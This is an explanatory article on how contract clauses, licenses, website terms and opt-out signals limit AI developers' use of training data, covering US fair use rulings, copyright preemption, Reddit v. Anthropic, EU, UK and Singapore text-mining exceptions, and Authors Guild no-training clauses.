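# Contract clauses, licenses and opt-out signals as limits on how AI developers use data

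## What clauses, licenses and signals can do in law

AI developers, the organizations that collect data to train or run AI models, use enormous quantities of text, images, music and code, much of which belongs to others. People who hold this material often try to control what developers do with it by writing clauses into contracts, posting terms on websites, attaching public licenses such as those of Creative Commons, or using machine-readable files to ask crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) to stay away. Lawyers call this private ordering, which means that parties make rules for themselves by contract, license, standard or custom, as opposed to legislation. The instruction "do not train on this" can appear in any of these forms, but its legal effect depends heavily on which form it takes.

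PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026), an article published on a business news site on July 1, has a tag in its page code that readers don't see. The tag is named "tdm-reservation" and has the value 1, by which the publisher reserves its rights over text and data mining, the automated analysis of works in bulk. For a publisher that wants to keep an article out of every training set, adding this tag is about the easiest step. The publisher could also add a sentence to the site's terms of use, or name AI crawlers in robots.txt, a text file at the root of a website in which the owner asks crawlers not to fetch certain pages. It could put the article behind a login, or sell access under a contract with a no-AI-training clause, which forbids using the covered material to train AI models. If a developer trained on the article anyway, the publisher could sue for copyright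 infringement.

### Contract, license, notice and signal

A contract binds the people who agreed to it and, with few exceptions, nobody else. The parties can use it to settle matters that copyright law doesn't cover. According to Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2026* (2026), a guide for practicing lawyers, agreements between rightsholders and AI developers routinely cover how long the developer may keep the data, when it must delete it, what usage it must report and how it must credit the source. The New York Times has a contract with Amazon that allows training, but that contract gives the newspaper no claim against an operator who never agreed to it and whose crawler copies a Times story from some other website.

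A license is permission to do something the law would otherwise let the rightsholder forbid. Copyright gives the owner control over copying, so a developer that copies an article needs either the owner's permission or a legal exception. If the material is outside copyright or an exception covers the use, the developer can disregard the license without infringing copyright. But many licenses are also contracts if the user accepted them, and the promises in them may then bind the user even where copyright does not.

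A notice, such as "no AI training" in a page footer, states what the owner claims or wants. It creates no duty by itself, but it can affect how a court views a reader's later conduct, because someone who copied after reading it can hardly claim ignorance. A notice also makes it harder to argue for an implied license, which is a permission that courts infer from the owner's conduct, such as putting a page on the open web with no restriction. Implied license is still disputed in court. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) describes a brief in which the publishers deny that any such license exists.

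A preference signal is a machine-readable statement of how content may be used, with no enforcement of its own. Robots.txt and the tag on the PYMNTS page are examples. (A login or a bot challenge is an access control, which blocks a visitor instead of making a request.) A signal has legal effect only if some rule attaches a consequence to it, and the US Copyright Act has no opt-out rule for AI training. In the European Union, the text and data mining (TDM) exception lets anyone run automated analysis on lawfully accessible works. For general uses, the exception no longer applies once the rightsholder has expressly reserved the work, a step known as a rights reservation or opt-out, and a developer may then need permission.

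### Conditions and covenants

The terms of a license do not all have the same legal weight, and the leading example is a dispute over model-train software. Robert Jacobsen managed an open-source group that wrote DecoderPro, a free program for configuring the chips that control the trains. Anyone could download it under the Artistic License, which allowed users to copy, change and redistribute the code provided that they marked their changes and met at least one further requirement, such as making the changes freely available. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing program that included parts of DecoderPro without the authors' names, the copyright notices or any description of what had changed. Katzer admitted the copying but argued that he had a license.

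The case then depended on whether the license terms the defendant had broken were conditions or covenants. A condition is a term on which the permission itself depends, so copying in breach of it can be infringement. A covenant is a promise that accompanies the permission, and a user who breaks it still has permission to copy. The trial court treated the Artistic License terms as covenants and refused Jacobsen a preliminary injunction, which would have ordered the defendant to stop while the case went on.

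In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit disagreed with the lower court and sent the case back. It relied partly on the license's wording, which called the terms "conditions" and granted rights "provided that" the user complied, a phrase that typically marks a condition under California contract law. The court also considered the terms' purpose. Attribution and a record of changes led later users back to the project, where they might contribute improvements, and the court regarded that as an economic return even though no money changed hands.

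The classification determined which remedies Jacobsen could get. Under the precedents that the court applied, a copyright owner who was likely to win could rely on a presumption of irreparable harm, which made an injunction much easier to obtain. Contract law offers no such presumption. Brooks Pierce's *Federal Circuit Says "Open Source" Licenses Are Enforceable Under Copyright Law*, a law firm's note on the case, lists two more advantages of a copyright claim: statutory damages, which a court can award for each work without proof of loss, and attorneys' fees. Contract damages normally require the claimant to show a loss, and at oral argument both sides conceded that there might be no way to calculate one. The Ninth Circuit, whose law governed the case, gave up the presumption of irreparable harm in 2011, so copyright's advantage on injunctions has shrunk, but its advantage on money remains,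 at least for works that the owner registered in time.

A publisher can use this distinction when drafting terms for its articles. "You may copy this article provided that you do not train an AI model on it" reads as a condition, while "The licensee agrees not to train an AI model on this article" reads as a covenant. The condition would be the better choice in most disputes, but it works only where the copying needs permission. If the law allows training without permission, a developer that breaks the condition loses a license it never needed. A developer that breaks the covenant has still broken a promise, and the publisher can sue over it unless copyright preemption bars the claim. Preemption is the US rule that federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that amount to copyright claims.

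### Fair use and the state of the US cases

In the United States, whether AI training needs permission depends mostly on fair use, a defense that permits some copying without the rightsholder's consent. Courts weigh four factors listed in the Copyright Act: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the work. Under the first factor, judges ask whether the use is "transformative", roughly whether it puts the work to a new purpose instead of replacing it. Courts have no formula for combining the factors, so a ruling on one product may be little help in predicting a ruling on another. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of November 5, 2026, US courts had not settled how fair use applies to AI training.

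In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within two days of each other on whether training language models on copyrighted books is fair use. Contreras (2026) summarizes the outcomes. In Bartz v. Anthropic, the judge held that training on books was fair use, but that building a general-purpose library out of pirated books was not (Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion). In Kadrey v. Meta, the judge thought that training on copyrighted works would usually not be fair use, but ruled for Meta because the authors' lawyers had presented too little evidence. Crowell & Moring's *AI Companies Prevail in Path Breaking Decisions on Fair Use* (2025) counts the pair as two wins for AI developers, while PYMNTS calls them opposite rulings. Both descriptions are defensible, because both developers won on training but the judges reasoned differently. They disagreed chiefly about market dilution,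 the theory that a model harms authors when it floods the market with competing works that copy none of theirs.

Bartz distinguished training from acquisition, which matters for clauses and signals because a developer can obtain a copy unlawfully even if it later uses the copy lawfully. Kadrey did not resolve the point because, as JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* explains, neither side had asked for summary judgment on whether Meta also distributed the books to other users while downloading them. Both cases concerned pirate libraries, so neither judge had to decide whether a copy that a crawler took despite a site's terms or robots.txt was also obtained unlawfully.

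The Third Circuit issued the first US appeals court decision on AI training on September 29, 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026). Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. Ross Intelligence, a startup, was building a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from court opinions. Its contractor, LegalEase, produced about 25,000 training memos, each with one question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" passages were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair.

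Ross's best fair use argument was that its customers saw only public court opinions, while the headnotes stayed inside the training process. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the judges accepted that this was "arguably" a slight difference but focused on why Ross copied the headnotes. Ross used them to build a product that helps researchers find relevant law, which is also what Westlaw uses them for, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best". Ross could have written its own questions from some ten million free judicial opinions. It used the headnotes because that was easier, which the court did not accept as an excuse. The factual character of headnotes slightly favored Ross on one factor, but market harm weighed against it because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw.

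The ruling's reach is debatable. Ross's system generated no text, and the Third Circuit called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning almost immediately in pending AI suits. The decision does not bind the courts in New York and California that are hearing the main generative AI cases. Its reasoning applies most clearly when a developer sells a product that competes with the work it copied. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot trained on one news article among billions of documents, though news publishers say that chatbots compete with them too.

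In the Ross dispute, Thomson Reuters sued for tortious interference with contract as well as infringement. That claim applies to an outsider who induces someone else to break an agreement, and it is one of the few ways a contract can affect a developer that never signed it. The appeal did not address that claim. Brinsa also describes a footnote on how Ross had tried to get into Westlaw, in one instance with a law-firm investor's credentials after learning that this violated Westlaw's terms. The judges wrote that such conduct counted against Ross to whatever extent good faith still matters in fair use. A contractual restriction can therefore have a small effect even when nobody sues for breach.

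The next big ruling will probably come from Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the combined suits of authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide fair use without a trial, and on November 6 he allowed outsiders to file 56 briefs (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). In California, the judge in the music publishers' suit against Anthropic appeared open at one October hearing to the view that training on song lyrics is fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). But at a later hearing, on October 30, she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

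### Four tests

Whether a clause, license or signal holds a developer back in practice depends on four questions.

Whether a clause, license or signal binds a developer often depends on how the developer got the data, because copyright applies even to people who never dealt with the owner, while a contract mostly binds only the parties to it. Data may pass from a publisher through a crawler operator, a company that assembles datasets and a labeling contractor before it reaches the developer, and the publisher may have dealt with none of them. Ross did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible for its contractor's copying, but other developers may.

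Contract terms and license conditions are not always enforceable. A developer that agreed to a term can avoid liability for breaking it if a court finds that copyright law preempts the contract claim, and even a perfectly drafted license condition can have no effect if the developer's use was fair use.

Enforcement also depends on whether anyone can detect a breach. The publisher's server logs may show that a crawler fetched the article, if the crawler identified itself, but not what happened to the copy afterwards. Few owners of a single web page will ever have the kind of evidence Thomson Reuters had. It could prove its case because experts could compare the training memos with the headnotes. Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that the memo questions closely resembled in wording, and the trial judge found copying beyond reasonable dispute in 2,243 of them.

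The last question is whether the remedy costs the developer more than compliance. If *p* is the chance that the owner detects a breach and wins, *L* the sum the developer would then pay, and *C* the cost of complying (license fees, filtering, the value of the data forgone), then on money alone the developer complies only when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. The choice between contract and copyright changes *L* greatly. For the free software in Jacobsen, contract damages might have been impossible to calculate. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that publishers are asserting 10.8 million works in the OpenAI litigation. US statutory damages for copyright infringement ordinarily start at $750 per work, so if all of those works qualified, the minimum would be $8.1 billion. Far fewer may qualify, because the owner must have registered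 in time and the parts of a compilation count as one work. For a small company, the cost of being sued may be enough of a deterrent on its own. Ross shut down its platform in 2021, five years before it lost the appeal, and blamed the expense of the litigation.

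## Website terms of use: when they bind a crawler and when copyright law overrides them

Most large websites publish terms of use, and many now forbid automated collection, AI training or both. The developers that crawl these sites have rarely signed anything. A site owner suing one of them for breach has to show that a contract exists without a signature, and also that copyright law does not displace the claim. American courts were already hearing arguments on both points around 2000, in disputes over phone listings and domain names. Both points are now at issue in Reddit's suit against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot.

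### How a contract forms without a signature

A contract requires both sides to agree, but they can agree through their conduct. A passenger who gets into a taxi agrees to pay the fare without saying so. Online, the clearest form of agreement is clicking an "I agree" button beside the terms, and courts routinely hold users to terms they accepted this way, whether or not they read them. Browsewrap terms are weaker. They are linked, usually from the page footer, and are meant to bind anyone who uses the site, without a click or signature. Reading one article doesn't look like acceptance unless the reader knew it was supposed to count.

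Most browsewrap cases therefore depend on knowledge. Visitors have actual notice if they knew of the terms, for example because the site's lawyers wrote to them. They have constructive notice if a reasonable person looking at the page would have realized that using the site meant accepting terms, and the law then treats them as if they knew. In Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered whether an online customer had accepted an arbitration clause in the bookseller's terms. Every page had a link to the terms, close to the buttons he clicked to check out. The court held that a nearby link does not give constructive notice unless the site also gives users some further notice or prompts them to do something that shows they agree.

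A crawler does not read the terms linked in a website's footer, so courts ask what its operators knew about them. The leading decision is Register.com v. Verio (2004), from the Second Circuit in New York. Register.com sold domain names, and its agreement with ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, required it to answer public queries about who had registered a name. Verio, which sold web hosting, wrote a program that queried the database every day and picked out new registrants for its sales staff to contact. Each answer came with a notice that anyone submitting a query agreed not to use the data for mass marketing. Verio admitted that it knew about the notice but argued that it had agreed to nothing when it submitted each query, because the notice arrived after the data.

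Judge Pierre Leval compared Verio to a visitor at a roadside apple stand. Someone who bites into an apple before seeing the price sign might owe nothing for that one, but someone who comes back every day for another apple can't keep claiming to have seen the sign too late. The court upheld an injunction against Verio. Verio had also pointed out that Register.com's agreement with ICANN did not allow Register.com to restrict the data so broadly. The court refused to let Verio rely on that agreement because Verio was not a party to it and it expressly gave no rights to outsiders.

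After Register.com, a site owner can tell a crawler's operator about the terms, keep a record of having done so, and treat each later visit as acceptance. Southwest Airlines did this to Kiwi.com, a travel site that scraped its fares and resold its tickets. Southwest sent letters, Kiwi carried on, and in 2021 a federal judge in Texas granted the airline a preliminary injunction for breach of its website terms. The weakness of this approach is that an operator like Verio plainly does not want to accept the terms. The law treats it as accepting them because it takes something the owner offers while knowing the terms attached. But if the operator was free to take it anyway, the owner has given nothing in exchange. A court that regards a public web page as open to everyone will therefore be slower to find a contract than one that regards each visit as a use of the owner's servers, which the owner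 may allow or refuse.

### Scraping while logged in and while logged out

hiQ Labs sold employers analyses of their own staff, including predictions of who was likely to quit, and built them by scraping LinkedIn profiles. LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017, and hiQ went to court. The Ninth Circuit held twice, in 2019 and 2022, that scraping pages open to the public probably does not violate the federal anti-hacking statute. Many people remember the case as a victory for scrapers, but hiQ lost in the end, on contract. It had accepted LinkedIn's user agreement while doing its own business on the site, and it had paid contractors who set up fake accounts to check profile data while logged in. In November 2022 Judge Edward Chen held that both the scraping and the fake accounts breached the agreement. He left for trial hiQ's defense that LinkedIn had known about the scraping for years and tolerated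 it. The next month hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn.

Chen also decided Meta v. Bright Data, in January 2024, and there the scraper won. Bright Data sells scraping tools and ready-made datasets, and it had been collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages. It had accepted Meta's terms by opening accounts on both services. But the terms regulated "use" of Facebook and Instagram, and Chen read that as excluding someone who views public pages without logging in. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Chen also rejected Meta's argument that the ban on scraping continued after Bright Data closed its accounts, because it would have permanently barred anyone who had ever opened an account from scraping public pages. Meta dropped the rest of the case within weeks.

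The ruling interprets one company's wording, so other site owners can avoid the same result by wording their terms differently. Meta later rewrote its own terms to cover automated collection whether or not the visitor is logged in. Better wording settles only what the terms cover, though. Account holders accepted the terms at sign-up, but a company without an account must have notice of them before they can bind it.

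### One post, five routes to a developer

Suppose a plumber posts a long answer explaining why a heating system keeps losing pressure on a forum. The forum's terms forbid automated collection and AI training without written permission, and they cover every visitor, logged in or not. Months later, the answer is in an AI developer's training data.

If one of the developer's employees opened an account and ran a script from it, the terms bind the developer, because the employee clicked "I agree" while working for the company. A false name on the account makes no difference, since a real person still accepted the terms. The developer is also bound if a contractor accepts them while acting on its instructions, as in hiQ's case. Unless copyright law preempts the claim, the forum can sue over both the scraping and the training.

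The developer may instead have sent its own crawler without logging in. There is probably no contract on a first visit if nobody at the company knows of the terms. After the forum writes to the developer, or the developer's engineers discuss the terms among themselves, each new visit looks more like one of Verio's daily queries. Most of the litigation is about this route, and the outcome depends on letters, emails and server logs.

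A third possibility is that the developer downloaded the answer from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. The forum's terms might bind Common Crawl, which visited the forum, if it had notice of them, but the developer never visited. Common Crawl warns in its own terms that site owners may have separate terms for the pages it collects, so the developer can hardly claim ignorance of such terms. But knowing about them is not enough, because the contract in Register.com came from taking what the owner offered, and the developer took its copy from the archive.

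Some companies send queries to Google in bulk and sell the text that comes back. If a customer buys pieces of the plumber's forum answer from one of them, the search engine's terms are the most likely to matter, because that is the site the scraper visited. The forum has a contract with the search engine, but neither the scraper nor its customer has accepted the forum's terms. When Reddit sued SerpApi, one of these companies, it relied on claims other than breach of contract.

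A paid reseller does have a contract with the developer, whose terms depend on how the reseller got the post. A reseller that licensed it from the forum may have had to promise to pass restrictions on to its customers. The developer then owes it to the reseller to follow those restrictions, and the forum can enforce them directly only if the contract shows that the parties meant to let the forum do so. A reseller that scraped the forum may be liable to the forum under the same rules as any other crawler operator. Its contract with the developer probably includes a warranty that the data is lawful, which protects the developer but not the forum.

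If the developer got the post from an archive, a search scraper or a reseller, the forum can still try a claim for tortious interference, as Thomson Reuters did against Ross. It would have to prove that the developer knew of the contract and did something to bring about the breach. Commissioning a scraper to collect that particular forum might qualify, but downloading a file that was already public almost certainly would not. Copyright applies however the developer got the post, but the plumber who wrote it usually owns the copyright, and the forum has only a nonexclusive license, which gives it no right to sue for infringement. Platforms that host other people's writing therefore depend on contract much more than publishers do.

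### Copyright preemption and the extra element

Even if a site owner has a valid contract, section 301 of the Copyright Act can defeat the claim. It displaces a state-law claim when the work falls within the subject matter of copyright and the right asserted is equivalent to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights.

The subject matter requirement is easy to satisfy. It covers text, images, recordings and compilations, and most appeals courts include material that copyright does not protect, such as the facts in a news report, because otherwise a state could give owners control over material that Congress left free. The equivalence requirement is harder to satisfy. A state claim is equivalent if a defendant can be liable just for copying, adapting, distributing, performing or displaying a work, which are the exclusive rights under copyright. The claim survives if it also requires an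 extra element that makes it different in kind from infringement. A trade secret claim survives, for example, because the claimant must show a breach of confidence. Requiring proof that the defendant copied deliberately does not make a claim different in kind.

Courts disagree about whether a promise is an extra element. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that it generally is. ProCD had spent more than $10 million combining over 3,000 telephone directories into a database on disc, which it sold cheaply to consumers and at a higher price to businesses. A license that appeared on the screen limited the consumer version to non-commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought that version and sold access to the listings on the web for less than ProCD charged businesses. Phone listings are not original enough for copyright, so ProCD needed the license to win. Judge Frank Easterbrook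 enforced it, reasoning that copyright is a right against everyone, while a contract affects only its parties and "strangers may do as they please". The license would not have bound someone who found the disc on the street. Easterbrook did not exempt every claim labeled as contract.

The Second Circuit took a narrower view of website terms in ML Genius v. Google (2022). Genius publishes song lyrics that its users transcribe, under license from the songwriters and music publishers who own them. Its terms forbid visitors to copy the lyrics for commercial use. Genius alleged that Google's lyric boxes contained its transcriptions, because a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes it had planted in some songs turned up in Google's results. The court accepted these allegations for the purposes of the ruling but held that copyright law overrode the contract claim. Genius was trying to stop copying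 and display, which copyright already reserves to the owner, and Google's alleged agreement to the terms did not make the claim different enough to survive. The same court had earlier allowed a claim on a promise to pay for an idea, because copyright gives nobody a right to payment as such. In 2023 the Supreme Court declined to hear Genius's appeal. The federal government had recommended this, partly because it doubted that Google had ever accepted the terms.

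Judge William Alsup in San Francisco, who decided Bartz a year later, dismissed a similar suit on other grounds in X Corp. v. Bright Data (May 2024). X, formerly Twitter, complained that Bright Data had scraped public posts and sold them in breach of its terms. Alsup separated the claims about access to X's systems from those about copying and selling posts. The access claims failed because X had not alleged real harm to its servers. The copying claims failed because of conflict preemption, a doctrine outside section 301 under which state law gives way if it obstructs the purposes of a federal statute. X's users keep the copyright in their posts and give X a nonexclusive license. Alsup reasoned that if X could use its terms to decide who may copy those posts, it would be running a private copyright system that Congress never authorized, and it could charge for uses that copyright law leaves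 free. Conflict preemption is more dangerous for platforms than section 301 because adding an extra element to the claim does not cure the conflict.

Differences in the facts explain some of the apparent conflict among the three decisions. Zeidenberg had bought a product and clicked through a license, while Genius's only evidence that Google had agreed to its terms was a footer link. ProCD had also gathered the listings itself, whereas Genius and X were trying to control writing that other people owned. Still, a clause that forbids visitors to copy pages for AI training looks much like the clause that failed in Genius.

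### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, on June 4, 2025 (O'Brien, 2025, *Reddit sues Anthropic for allegedly sneaking user comments to train Claude AI*). Reddit alleged that Anthropic's bots had scraped the site to train Claude despite a user agreement that forbids it. The complaint made five claims, all under California law and none for copyright infringement: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels (interference with property, here servers), tortious interference with Reddit's contracts with its users, and unfair competition.

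On July 3 Anthropic moved the case to federal court. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit's AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025), it argued that copyright law preempted the contract, enrichment and interference claims and parts of the unfair competition claim. It did not argue this for the trespass claim. A defendant usually can't move a case just because it has a federal defense. It can if there is complete preemption, which applies where federal law has taken over a subject so thoroughly that a state claim about it counts as a federal claim from the beginning. Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025) asked for the case to go back to state court. Without conceding preemption, it argued that Anthropic had at most an ordinary defense, which it should raise there. Anthropic couldn't use the other usual route into federal court, which is for parties from different states,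 because both companies are based in San Francisco. Reddit's lawyers also compared the dispute to a bookstore, writing that whether Anthropic may steal books from the store is a separate question from whether it may train on books it obtained lawfully.

Anthropic answered that "mere labels" could not change what the suit was about. Reddit has fairly plain reasons to avoid copyright claims. Its users write the posts, and an intellectual property lawyer told Bloomberg Government, in *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, that copyright claims are harder to prove and state law gives Reddit "more levers". At a hearing on March 24, 2026, Judge Trina Thompson pressed Anthropic's lawyer on his claim that scraping is equivalent to copying, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judge Primed to Remand Reddit's Anthropic AI Scraping Suit* (2026). The transcript also records him conceding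 that the user agreement lets bots onto the site but prohibits scraping, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*.

Thompson's March 30 order sent all five claims back to state court. She agreed with Anthropic that posts and comments fall within the subject matter of copyright. But she agreed with Reddit that the claims are not equivalent to copyright claims, because each requires an extra element. The table draws on accounts of the order in Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* and Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026).

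| Claim | Extra element that Thompson found |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Limits in the user agreement on methods of access, on commercial scraping and on conduct that impairs Reddit's systems |
| Unjust enrichment | Bypassing technical safeguards, breaking access restrictions and misrepresenting compliance |
| Trespass to chattels | The same conduct as for unjust enrichment |
| Tortious interference | Privacy rights that Reddit's contracts give its users |
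| Unfair competition | The alleged trespass and interference, an unfair advantage from taking the content, and public statements that Anthropic obeys robots.txt |

Some of these elements are stronger against preemption than others. Copyright law doesn't govern how a visitor reaches a page or how much load a bot puts on a server, and the privacy promises protect people from exposure, whether or not anyone makes money from their words. A ban on scraping for commercial use is weaker because it is much closer to what Genius tried to enforce. Unjust enrichment is also vulnerable. In August 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed Reddit's unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims in the SerpApi case as preempted, according to Mealey's *Judge* (2026), a legal news report. The facts there were different, but two of the five kinds of claim that survived in San Francisco failed in New York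 within five months.

Thompson's order decided only where the case would be heard. The party that removes a case must justify the removal, and a federal court must send the case back to state court if it has any doubt about its jurisdiction. A judge could therefore think preemption quite likely and still remand. Some sentences in the order read like a verdict, including one that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic contractually. But as Rijo points out, those sentences rest on allegations that Anthropic had not yet had to answer, and Anthropic's lawyer had described the supposed contract at the hearing as "an allegation of a bargain". Federal law also bars appeals from most such orders, so no higher court was going to review the reasoning.

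Back in state court, Anthropic raised preemption again, this time as an ordinary defense. It filed a demurrer in June 2026, arguing that Reddit's complaint fails in law even if every fact in it is true. MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026) quotes its central argument, that Reddit wants to enforce rights "equivalent to, but in conflict with," those that the Copyright Act protects. "Equivalent" comes from section 301, and "in conflict with" points to the doctrine that Alsup applied to X. Anthropic also argued that the complaint alleged too few facts to support any claim.

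Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on the demurrer on August 12. According to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026), Anthropic argued that all of Reddit's claims ultimately rest on the copying of publicly available content. Reddit replied that Anthropic had also violated its privacy policies and other duties about the use of user data. Miller (2026) reported in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* that Kahn seemed receptive to the privacy argument but gave no sign of how he would rule. It is unclear whether he has ruled since. In late September, Rijo still described Reddit's claims as allegations that Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits.

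Kahn does not have to follow Thompson, but he must follow California's appeals courts. In Kabehie v. Zoland (2002), a dispute over rights in music recordings, the California Court of Appeal refused to treat every promise as an extra element. Under its approach, copyright law overrides a promise that merely repeats the duty not to copy, but not one that creates a duty unknown to copyright. That could split Reddit's contract claim, leaving the limits on access enforceable but not the limits on what Anthropic does with the text afterwards. Even if the whole claim survives, Reddit will have to prove that Anthropic accepted the agreement, and the two companies disagree about what the server records show.

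### Contract and fair use

Critics of these suits argue that they let plaintiffs get around fair use, because contract law has no equivalent defense. A developer could persuade one court that its training was fair use and still lose a contract claim in another over the same copying. Something similar happened with software in Bowers v. Baystate Technologies (2003), where the Federal Circuit enforced a license that forbade buyers to reverse engineer a program, or take it apart to study how it worked, even though doing so can be fair use. Judge Timothy Dyk, dissenting in part, thought two companies could give up fair use in a negotiated contract, but a seller should not be able to remove it by printing a term on the package.

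Judge Dyk's objection to shrinkwrap licenses applies more strongly to website terms, because packaged software at least had a buyer. Platform terms are also odd in that the party enforcing the restriction did not write the material. A plumber who answers a question on a forum might be glad to see the answer in a training set, and the forum could still forbid it. The forum could also sell the answer over the plumber's objection, if its members' terms allow that. Reddit has licensed its members' posts to Google and OpenAI.

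Site owners can reasonably reply that if they couldn't set conditions on visits, more of them would put their pages behind logins and paywalls, which would make access harder for human readers as well as bots. Easterbrook made a version of this argument in ProCD, reasoning that consumers got the database cheaply because the license kept businesses from buying at the consumer price. The case law does not show how many sites would close their pages if courts refused to enforce their terms.

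Owners also rely on Easterbrook's point that contracts create no rights against the world. This holds up well when a developer got its copy from the archive, the search scraper or the reseller in the plumber's case, since the forum then has no contract claim against the developer apart from the narrow one for interference. It is less convincing when the owner of a public page claims that its terms bind every visitor, because almost anyone might visit. Everyone gets the same terms, nobody negotiates, and after a warning letter even a company that refuses the terms may be treated as having accepted them.

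The two arguments cannot both be fully right. If a contract binds only people who clicked "I agree", everyone else may still copy, so the contract leaves fair use largely intact but gives a site owner little protection against a developer with other sources. Terms that bind every visitor protect the owner better but look more like the private copyright system that worried Alsup. The safest clauses for a site owner to draft today limit how a machine may reach the pages, since copyright gives no right over access to a server. Most owners want a ban on training, but that clause is the most exposed to preemption. Access claims have a different weakness, because the harm from a crawler's visits may amount to a modest server bill.

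### Laws that void or allow such terms

Congress has never said whether a contract can override fair use, so American judges have had to decide the question by interpreting a preemption clause written in 1976. Other legislatures have addressed it directly in legislation.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 covers scientific research by research organizations and cultural heritage institutions, and Article 4 covers everyone else, including commercial AI developers. Article 7 makes contract terms unenforceable if they conflict with Article 3 or with the directive's exceptions for teaching and preservation, but it does not protect Article 4 in the same way. A university laboratory can therefore mine a journal it subscribes to even if the subscription contract forbids it, while a company may be held to such a contract. The directive's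 preamble also mentions a website's terms and conditions as one way to opt out of Article 4. Even if the crawler's operator never accepted the terms and no contract formed, they may still count as a rights reservation and remove the exception. Courts have disagreed about whether terms written in ordinary prose are machine-readable enough for that purpose.

Section 29A of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act, which took effect in 2014, allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. Contract terms that would prevent such copying are unenforceable. Commercial developers cannot rely on this exception. A British publisher suing a commercial developer has less need for a contract claim than an American publisher, because the developer has no general defense of transformative use.

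Singapore has gone furthest in the developers' favor. Its Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for computational data analysis, including commercial use, and section 187 voids contract terms that exclude or restrict this right. The user must have lawful access to the work. The Act's examples of unlawful access include getting around a paywall and breaking a database's terms of use, other than terms that section 187 voids. A site can therefore charge for access, but once a developer has paid, a no-AI-training clause has no effect on analysis that the Act permits.

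These laws protect users of copyright works, but much useful data is not copyright material. Ryanair v. PR Aviation, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in 2015, concerned such data. PR Aviation ran a Dutch website that compared flight prices, and it took some of its data from Ryanair's site, where visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that banned automated extraction for commercial purposes. The Dutch courts had found that neither copyright nor the separate EU right that rewards investment in databases covered Ryanair's data. PR Aviation argued that the EU's database directive still protected its use of the data, because the directive voids contract terms that stop a lawful user from doing certain things, such as extracting small parts of a database. The Court of Justice held that these safeguards apply only to databases that the directive protects, so Ryanair could impose whatever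 limits Dutch contract law allowed. Oddly, this means the owner of an unprotected database can forbid all extraction by anyone who ticks the box, although the owner of a protected one must tolerate some.

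## No-AI-training clauses in negotiated contracts

A signed contract settles whether the parties agreed to its terms, which website owners often have trouble proving against AI developers. It can still be unclear whom the contract binds and which uses of the data it covers. In book contracts, the publisher signs but the AI developer doesn't, so a no-AI-training clause doesn't bind the developer. A lawsuit in Washington, D.C., between two legal research companies centers on which uses their contract covers.

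### What authors can reserve

The Authors Guild, a national writers' organization, offers *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses* for American authors who want to keep their books out of AI training. Under the main clause, the author keeps the right to reproduce, distribute, adapt or otherwise use the book for training generative AI and for "use in any AI outputs", and the publisher can't license anyone else to do these things. The second purpose matters because a developer can use a book without training on it. In retrieval, for instance, software looks up passages when a user asks a question and passes them to a model, which writes the answer.

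The clause has one exception, for AI tools that the publisher uses in its normal internal operations, such as marketing. The Guild tells authors that they will probably have to accept this exception and should keep it narrow. The exception does not make clear whether the publisher may train those internal tools on the book.

A second, optional clause lists AI uses that the publisher may license to others and suggests how to divide the income. The author gets 80 to 90 percent from training licenses and half from retrieval, and keeps the rights to any use that the parties leave out or cross out. Cambridge University Press, by comparison, has offered its book authors 20 percent. Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo (2026), in *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI*, a white paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), calculate what that share would be worth if a developer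 paid $5 million for the roughly 141,000 books that Cambridge published between 2014 and 2024. Each book would earn its author about $7. Even at the Guild's rates, it would earn only $28 to $32.

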